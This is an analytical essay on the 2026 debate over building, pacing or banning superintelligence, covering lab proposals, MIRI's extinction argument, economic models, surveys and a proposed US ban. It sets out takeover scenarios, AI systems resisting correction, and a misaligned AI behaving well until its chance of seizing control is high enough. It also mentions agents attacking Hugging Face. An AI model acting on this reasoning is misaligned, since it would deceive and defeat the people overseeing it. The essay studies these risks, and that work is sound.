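Building superintelligence slowly would delay its arrival but wouldn't settle how capable it should eventually become. Wang raised that question on 22 November, in the same post that declared superintelligence was arriving. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". TheWrap reports that he also called it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that all that's left is to make it safe. He thinks the whole industry would have to leave its "default path".

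Wang's post did not propose a rule, but in a follow-up he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on every lab to spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving customers instead of on recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could audit compliance with such a rule more easily than with a promise to be careful. But the rule would limit only the share of computing power that goes into self-improvement, not the amount. If a lab limited that share to a tenth and its stock of chips doubled each year, the computing power available for self-improvement would double too. The rule would also require little change from Meta if it already planned to use most of its chips to serve its billions of users.

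Eight days later, OpenAI called for limits on AI's lead over people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind.

If we value control only as protection against a misaligned AI, there would be no reason to limit a perfectly aligned one. A limit could also prevent benefits, since the system it rules out might have cured diseases that a weaker one could not. OpenAI answers that people's agency and control over their own future matter in themselves. A more cautious defence is that nobody could be sure that a system far beyond human understanding was perfectly aligned. The limit would then protect against a mistake about alignment,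 and it would make sense to relax it as researchers got better at checking.

OpenAI has not said how far ahead of people a system may get, or who would stop a company that exceeded that limit. It says society should decide where the limit is. That is reasonable for a decision this large, but it means the limit does not yet require any company, including OpenAI, to do anything differently.

### Measuring the limit with perplexity

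OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, then

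perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. If a model gives three correct tokens a probability of 0.9 and the fourth only 0.001, its perplexity over the four is about 6.

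Perplexity has advantages over exams for setting thresholds. Exams stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, whereas perplexity can keep falling by small amounts. Developers can also often predict perplexity before a training run from the size of the model and the amount of data, so a regulator could apply a threshold before the model exists.

One weakness is that different labs test on different data. Legal contracts repeat the same formulas and are easy to predict, so a perplexity of 4 on contracts is much less impressive than on poetry. Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has 5.7, though neither predicts better. A shared test that no model had seen in training, scored per character instead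 of per token, would mostly solve both problems.

The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity only measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. It doesn't measure what the model can achieve by working on a problem for hours, using tools or cooperating with a thousand copies of itself. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was dangerous partly because of abilities like these. A company close to a threshold could improve its model's reasoning without changing its perplexity. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which should help, but those evaluations would have to measure the most worrying abilities.

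Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people. Language models already predict text better than humans do, yet they still fail at some things that most people find easy. The formula doesn't determine which perplexity would mean a model is too far ahead, so someone would have to decide. For the first threshold, OpenAI would ask companies mainly about monitorability, meaning how well they can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

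### Who would write the rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write them and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulator honest once it can switch off an AI.

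Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, which is why he wants a law. Anthropic's proposals also put most of the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals. In June, Amodei had already moved from proposing transparency rules to proposing binding ones in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the accompanying framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt. That is a good answer to the charge that the rules would crush small companies today, but a start-up that grew large enough to compete would still have to follow rules that its rivals had helped to write.

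Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is also partly justified, because an agency that can extend a waiting period indefinitely can in effect forbid a company to make progress. Congress could cap the extensions or let companies appeal to a court, but any such safeguard would also make it harder to hold back a dangerous model.

There is evidence that Anthropic's interests affect its proposals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. He thinks it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. In Part 2, Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further "in most areas", and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. How much state law it would override depends largely on which areas he excludes.

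Anthropic's voluntary steps are hard to check from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic decides for itself when the safety work is finished and what counts as safety research. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before it listed its shares. But even this critic accepts that some delay took place, because lying in a prospectus is illegal.

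Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve the problem, because they could see the schedules and what the models were doing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but says labs have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. He expects risk reports and audits to be easy to game unless the law specifies who judges them and what happens when a company fails.

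### Whether slowing down is enough

Other critics think that Amodei's plan would only delay disaster. Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, says that the law must forbid AI too powerful for people to control. On this view, more time doesn't help if researchers have no method that would work on a superintelligence, because even a careful company would then build a system it couldn't control.

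Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. On CNN he added that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of the technology, which would make things likely to go wrong.

The argument about authoritarian states counts against a pause that only Americans observe, but much less against one that China verifiably joins. The benefits are a reason not to stop for ever, but they could justify waiting several years if the wait made success much more likely. So Amodei's case against even a worldwide pause depends heavily on the claim that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

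Amodei argues that careful companies make the rest of the industry safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after hearing about it a few times. He admits that this works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. If the practices are inadequate for superintelligence, as Mowshowitz believes, the harm from speeding up the field may outweigh the benefit of other companies copying them.

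Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. He has not said what would convince him. The policy analyst Nathan Calvin points out that the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, dropped an earlier promise to slow or stop on its own if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, he and many of his critics disagree mainly about whether such a pause is achievable.

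## The case against building it until it is shown to be safe

Many people who want an indefinite pause believe that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make that case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default. Their claim is narrower than the title and covers only systems built with something like current techniques and understanding.

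Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the "extinction doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They also apply the term to people who expect humanity to survive but permanently lose power. They contrast it with a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters also expect superintelligence soon but think its owners will control it and could use it to dominate everyone else.

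### The argument in five premises

The book relies heavily on stories and analogies. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter text on the institute's website, makes much the same case more directly. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers cannot choose a system's goals by training it.
2. A very intelligent system need not be benevolent.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist correction.
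4. A superintelligence that tried to take control from people could succeed.
5. Nobody could undo the first serious failure, so developers would have no chance to learn from it.

A "goal" here is an outcome that a system keeps working towards, changing its plans when something gets in the way. The system doesn't have to feel desire. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which pursues a win relentlessly and presumably feels nothing.

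MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. To be 90% sure that all five premises are true, you have to be about 98% sure of each, assuming the ones before it. If you gave each premise 80%, you would be only 33% sure of the conclusion. These calculations show how little doubt MIRI's figure allows, but they can mislead, because people rarely call any single step nearly certain, so almost any argument looks weak when split into enough steps. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by a writer who agrees with about half of the book, concludes that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

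### Whether developers can choose the goals

Training rewards a model for its output, but different goals can produce the same output. A model that earns high ratings may have learned to help people or to please its raters, and it will behave the same way in either case until it gets a chance to fool the raters.

MIRI distinguishes "outer alignment", which means picking a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, from "inner alignment", which means getting that goal into the system at all. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem and explains it mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection in effect trained our ancestors to pass on their genes, but people ended up wanting things that used to go along with that, such as sweet and fatty food. Those desires served us well until we learned to manufacture junk food.

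This is probably the most contested premise. Developers can study a model, change the data and train it again, whereas evolution had no aim and could not inspect the results. Developers may also not need to get the goals exactly right. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing might acquire an idea of kindness close enough to ours for us to be safe with it, much as children are usually safe with parents whose values are imperfect. In one of the critiques listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be.

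MIRI replies that a model can know what people value without caring about it, so passing an ethics test shows only that the model has the knowledge. Goals that are close to ours in familiar situations may also diverge from ours once a system has options that no human ever had. Similarly, our taste for sugar led our ancestors to nourishing food, but now that sweets are easy to get, it leads many people to eat badly.

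Neither side can measure how closely a system's goals must match human values for it to be safe, and Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions they leave open. There is good reason to believe that developers can't yet verify a system's goals. This is a weaker claim than saying the goals will be lethal, and it doesn't support putting the risk at 90%. But it may be enough for people who only want companies to wait until they can show that a system is safe.

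### Whether intelligence brings benevolence

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, so a system could be brilliant at making paperclips and care about nothing else. The thesis is only that such a system is possible. To show that one is likely, its defenders also need the premise about training.

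The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system that could outperform people at everything would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A machine intelligent enough to take over the world should therefore also be able to see that making paperclips is not worth it.

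Häggström (2021) concludes in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument still holds. A system that can examine its goals has no reason to drop them just because it can examine them, since it would judge any replacement by the goals it already has. Similarly, someone who learns that natural selection shaped her to spread her genes doesn't usually decide to have as many children as possible, because she understands that "purpose" without sharing it.

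There may be moral truths, and anyone who fully understands them may want to act on them. But philosophers have disagreed about this for centuries, and many highly intelligent people have done terrible things, so it would be rash to rely on a machine's intelligence to make it good.

### Why a system might resist correction

Philosophers call this premise the instrumental convergence thesis, because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. Money, computing power, influence and staying switched on help with almost any project. A system also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it can expect to achieve less of its current goal if they do. MIRI imagines an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. If a person stands in the way, the AI has the same reason to get past her as it would have to get past a wall.

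How much an AI system would gain by seizing resources depends on its goal. One that cares only about answering today's question would gain little from seizing a power station. Some researchers are trying to design systems that care only about the short term or are indifferent to being shut down. MIRI replies that companies are trying to build agents that can work for weeks on difficult projects, which an agent can't do if it gives up whenever something gets in its way. The persistence that makes such an agent useful would also make it more dangerous if its goal was wrong.

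Having a reason to resist is also different from resisting. Suppose that a misaligned system gets a value of C from cooperating with people, R from taking control, and nothing if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is q, trying is worthwhile only when

q · R > C, or q > C/R

If a system with bad goals would get a tenth as much from cooperating as from taking control, it does best to cooperate until its chance of taking control passes 10%. Such a system may therefore be quite safe while it is weak. But for the same reason, we can learn little from a weak system's good behaviour about what it would do if it were stronger.

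### Whether it could win, and whether we would get a second chance

MIRI asks us to picture superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In a week, they would do nearly 200 years of thinking. MIRI expects such a nation to defeat us with better technology, just as a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one.

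The obvious objection is that developing technology also takes experiments and factories, which take time. This is why Amodei expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold, not 10,000-fold. MIRI accepts that there would be delays, but thinks a fast mind would plan each test carefully, use simulations, and favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that it could build and test quickly. Weaker AI systems might help people defend themselves, if they were not misaligned too. According to Lawfare, whether a takeover would succeed is another open question.

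People who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases within a decade cannot easily reject this premise, because the same knowledge would help it design a pathogen. It also might not have to invent anything, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used no new physics.

MIRI's last premise is about learning from mistakes. Developers make today's models usable by trial and error, which works only if they survive the errors. The inequality shows why a long run of success might not be evidence that a system is aligned. Below the threshold C/R, an aligned system and a misaligned one would both cooperate, so the first clear sign of a difference might come from a system already strong enough to win.

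Real systems are unlikely to be so calculating. Some will misjudge their chances and act too early, which would let developers study the failure while they could still contain it. The July attack was arguably a warning of this kind, whatever the agents' aims were. "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that is also on 80,000 Hours' list, makes a different complaint in its title, that the theory cannot be proved wrong. If bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour is consistent with it, it is hard to see what test the theory could fail before the catastrophe.

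The theory could be true even though it is hard to test, and researchers might one day test it with better tools for looking inside models. Warnings make the premise less certain than MIRI suggests, but they help only if developers can fix what caused them. MIRI argues that when developers train a model to stop showing dangerous thoughts, they may only teach it to hide them.

### Whether a superintelligence would gain by sparing us

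The five premises imply that a misaligned superintelligence would have the motive and the means to take everything. The economist Henry Thompson accepts that it would be misaligned, greedy and stronger than us, but doubts that taking everything would be in its interest. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He then changes the scenario to make people's position steadily worse.

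| People's situation | Why the ASI might hold back | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trading costs it less than the punishment | Punishing costs people more than the theft did |
| They can't punish it, but can move to a rival ASI | If it takes too much, they leave | The ASIs collude, or nobody can leave |
| One ASI rules them all | If it takes too much, they produce less next year | It cares too little about next year |
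| The ASI has only one chance to take anything | People produce only enough to live on unless it pays in advance | It won't wait for delivery, so it ignores them and they stay poor |

The case of a single ruler is the most important, because it is closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down and rules a territory does better by taxing people than by robbing them of everything. Let S be what the ASI gets by taking everything this year, s what it gets each year afterwards from people who have lost the means or the will to produce, and T what it could get every year in taxes. If the ASI values next year's zinc at a fraction δ of this year's, it taxes people whenever

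δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose taking everything yields 100 tons this year and 10 a year after that, while taxes yield 40 a year. The ASI prefers taxes if its discount factor δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Since a digital system has no natural lifespan, Thompson expects it to be patient and to exceed this threshold easily. He also warns against making AI systems short-sighted in the hope that they will seek less power, because a short-sighted ASI would have less reason to leave anything for next year.

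He concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't impose credible punishments, that they can't leave, and that the ASI is short-sighted. But his model also assumes that the zinc comes from human work. If the ASI could instead remove people and have its own machines produce r tons a year from the same land and ore, we would have to replace s with r. If r is larger than T, say 50 tons instead of 40, the ASI does better by taking everything, both in the first year and in every year after that. It then has no reason to spare us, however patient it is, and more patience gives it more reason to remove us because it puts more weight on the later gains.

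MIRI makes this point with horses. After the car arrived, people did not go on trading with horses, and sent many of them to the glue factory. Economists sometimes answer with Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. Thompson uses the same law to argue that an ASI would leave zinc to us and save its own computing power for harder problems. The law shows that human labour could have some value to an ASI, but not that it would be worth more than the land, energy and food that keep us alive, which the ASI could use for something else. People might also build a rival ASI, which gives the first one another reason not to leave them alone.

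The same problem affects trading on credit. Thompson is right that nobody can steal zinc that people have not yet produced, but the ore is already in the ground, where an ASI could take it. He does consider an ASI that needs nothing from us and harms us only as a side effect, the way a factory pollutes a river, and suggests that we might pay it to stop. But it's unclear what we could offer such a system, or what would make it keep its side of the bargain.

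Thompson's argument is therefore most useful for a period in which AI systems are powerful but still depend on human workers, mines and power stations. It gives them a reason to be moderate, at least until they can replace us. Even while they depend on us, the result could be grim, because Thompson says his reasoning applies equally to enslavement, in which a rational owner would provide healthcare and education to the extent that they raised output. Such an owner would have no reason to look after people who cost more than they produce. Humanity would survive, but by the usual definition it would have lost control.

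### What experts think the risk is

People often cite surveys and famous researchers as evidence that the danger is real. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest such survey of its time, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% replied, or 2,778 people.

For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

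The answers depended on the wording. When respondents were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median was again 5%. When others were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests many had no settled estimate.

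The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. The true share of researchers who put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more could range from about 6%, if all nonrespondents would have given a lower figure, to about 91%, if they would all have said 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but researchers who worry about extinction may well be more likely to answer questions about it.

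Individual estimates vary even more, partly because they are about different things.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | Extinction, unless governments act aggressively and soon |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat" |
| Jan Leike, August 2023 | 10% to 90% | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
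| Dario Amodei, by 2025 | 10% to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilization |

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has also said that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable estimate of the risk to give governments. Such figures show that concern about extinction is common among people who understand the technology, but not how large the risk is, because nobody has a record of predicting what a superintelligence would do. The survey is also three years old and predates AI agents that can work for hours on their own.

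Some insiders have acted on their fears. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, that month called "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path.

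### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, among them Hinton and Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and sets two conditions for lifting it:

1. There is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably".
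2. There is strong public buy-in.

Unlike Amodei's waiting period, this ban has no fixed length. It also puts the burden of proof on the companies, since scientific disagreement would be enough to keep it in force. The Statement doesn't say who would decide that a consensus exists or how to measure public support.

A harder problem is showing that a superintelligence is safe without building one. If tests on weaker systems are poor evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, as MIRI argues, then no number of successful tests would satisfy the first condition. Researchers would need a theory good enough to predict how a system will behave once it is strong enough to take over. MIRI says that developing one could take several generations of researchers, so a ban until superintelligence is shown to be safe could last for the rest of most people's lives.

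### A draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would put such a ban into practice. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. It limits AI training by the total number of computing operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
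- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

The upper limit on computation is strict enough that a developer could not repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

Verification relies on frontier training needing thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The owners would have to move them to monitored sites, where inspectors would check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s anywhere else. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to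 reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer could get the results of a 10²⁴ run from an unmonitored 10²² run in just over four years. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

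Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would lose its lead, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could also leak secrets, and governments could abuse their powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues consider that abuse a smaller danger than leaving a superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. If sanctions failed to stop a country from building a superintelligence, the treaty would let others "disrupt" the project by other means, which might include force.

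They want to be able to halt for decades, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies it. That depends on whose lives count. By the simple calculation above, each year of delay has to cut the risk by 0.73 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If the risk is 10% and superintelligence would otherwise prevent every death, a halt could meet that standard for at most 14 years, even if it removed the risk completely. A longer halt makes sense only if the risk is higher, the benefits are smaller or future generations count as well. Many people would accept at least one of these conditions, but the 10% figure alone doesn't settle whether to halt for decades.

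The draft may also be out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would work if governments adopted it right away. They warned that once AI systems could do much of the work of AI research, controlling training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also need to control how people used existing models. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, so a treaty signed today would probably have to be more intrusive than the draft.

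### The Sanders and Casar bill

The main US proposal for a ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced in the Senate on 23 September 2026 and Casar in the House a day later. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had its staff and rules in place, companies could not train or modify any system above 10²⁵ operations, or deploy one they had not yet released. After that, they would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

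The bill's penalties are severe. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, people who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that a court could dissolve a company. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, without which a ban would bind only American developers.

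The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than Bostrom does. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the definition as covering any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system could meet the first test by being slightly better than people at most things, which is closer to AGI. The second test is nearer to what worries MIRI, but regulators would have to judge in advance whether a system could overpower humanity. The bill's ban is also permanent, unlike the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which includes conditions for ending it, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift the bill's ban.

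The bill has not become law, and in early November it was still with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Its chances have improved because the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the bill, wants the party to take up the ban on its first day in charge.

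But many Democrats have not endorsed a ban, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the party will do about AI. They count 56 Democratic votes in the next Senate, where ending debate on a bill usually takes 60, and at least 259 in the House. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". If he vetoed a ban, supporters would need 67 senators and about 290 representatives to override him.

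## The case that superintelligence is the wrong goal

People who want to hurry towards superintelligence and people who want to ban it usually agree that the goal is coherent and that current research leads towards it. Other critics reject one or both of these assumptions. Some say that the concept is confused, some that current methods will never produce superintelligence, and some that pursuing it takes attention and money from reducing present harms and building useful tools. The same people often make all three claims, but each needs its own defence. The first two conflict, because language models can only be the wrong way to reach superintelligence if the word describes something.

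### Whether intelligence is one thing

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give the most careful version of the claim about the concept in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking and planning, and we overlook most of what we do badly. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

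Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the brain is general in another sense, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. For example, any rule that predicts the third digit of a three-digit binary sequence from the first two is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences. But in the real world some patterns are more common than others, and a system that learns them can do better than people at a great many tasks at once. The theorem rules out a machine that is best at everything, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require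 that.

An article in the magazine Persuasion goes further and calls intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue. If so, Wang's "1000x smarter" has no clear meaning, and OpenAI will struggle to define how far ahead of people a system may get. But we can compare two minds without a single scale, just as a decathlete who beats another in all ten events is the better athlete however we weigh the events. Bostrom's superintelligence would outperform people in nearly every domain.

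The same article says that self-improvement must level off eventually. That is probably true, but the limit may be as far above human ability as it is in chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important we do and also fill gaps in our abilities. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is a clearer target than AGI, but a machine that reached it and then learned our most important skills would come close to Bostrom's superintelligence. Their argument is therefore a stronger case against the vocabulary than for companies aiming at something less powerful. The results of 2026 hardly affect the argument, because AI progressed much faster in mathematics than in housework, which is what we should expect if intelligence is many abilities instead of one.

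### Whether language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, a co-author of that paper, is also the best-known critic of current methods. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, and left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. According to Brown University (2026), he told an audience there that the industry had bet hundreds of billions of dollars on large language models (LLMs) reaching human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS".

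His reason is that LLMs learn mainly from text, while the physical world is messier and harder to predict. He wants "world models", which predict what will happen after an action. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) describes his design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). In outline, an encoder E turns each observation into a short summary. If x is what the system observes now, a is an action and y is what it observes next, training adjusts a predictor P so that

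P(E(x), a) ≈ E(y)

The system predicts the summary instead of every detail. It can learn that a dropped glass will break without predicting where each splinter lands. To plan, it compares the predicted results of several actions and picks the best.

Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* that Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in October to have shown that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If that holds up, size alone can't make up for the wrong kind of training, but it wouldn't show that LLMs have stopped improving in other ways.

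The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that LLMs lack real reasoning. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he discussed an experiment in which models failed at a puzzle that an AI program had solved in 1957, even when they were given the solution procedure. He concluded that the chances of such models reaching AGI "seem truly remote". In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon.

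Sixteen months later, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for checking proofs. A day later, the organization behind Lean had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The puzzle may have shown something about how models reason, but it was a poor guide to what they could help achieve.

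In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but points out that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. Earlier, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's new proofs might be a step towards AGI, or might come from a clever use of Lean in a field where a computer can check every answer, in which case they would not be evidence about other fields. This claim is more modest than the one he made in 2025, and nothing published since has refuted it.

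But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because LLMs could be a dead end in themselves and still help researchers find the design that replaces them. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including whether one AI is better than another. LeCun grants that LLMs are already very capable at coding.

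LeCun's remaining evidence concerns physical skills. When Musk called the Riemann proof superintelligence, LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). One reader fairly answered that the teenager had 17 years of training first, but LeCun can reply that this training didn't include billions of hours of driving data. The proof doesn't answer his objection, which is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence has arrived. It is a weaker reason to think that LLMs can't transform science or break into computers, since neither requires driving.

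LeCun has sometimes been less absolute. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he allows that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". His own goal is no more modest, since he hopes that world models will go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". A system that picks actions by their predicted results is an agent, so if his approach works, the arguments about misaligned agents apply to it too.

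### Whether the goal is a distraction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, offer the best-known alternative to thinking in terms of superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming "a separate species". They mean "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, deserves more attention than intelligence. On that view, a brilliant system can do little without access to networks, money or laboratories, so the access people give it matters a great deal.

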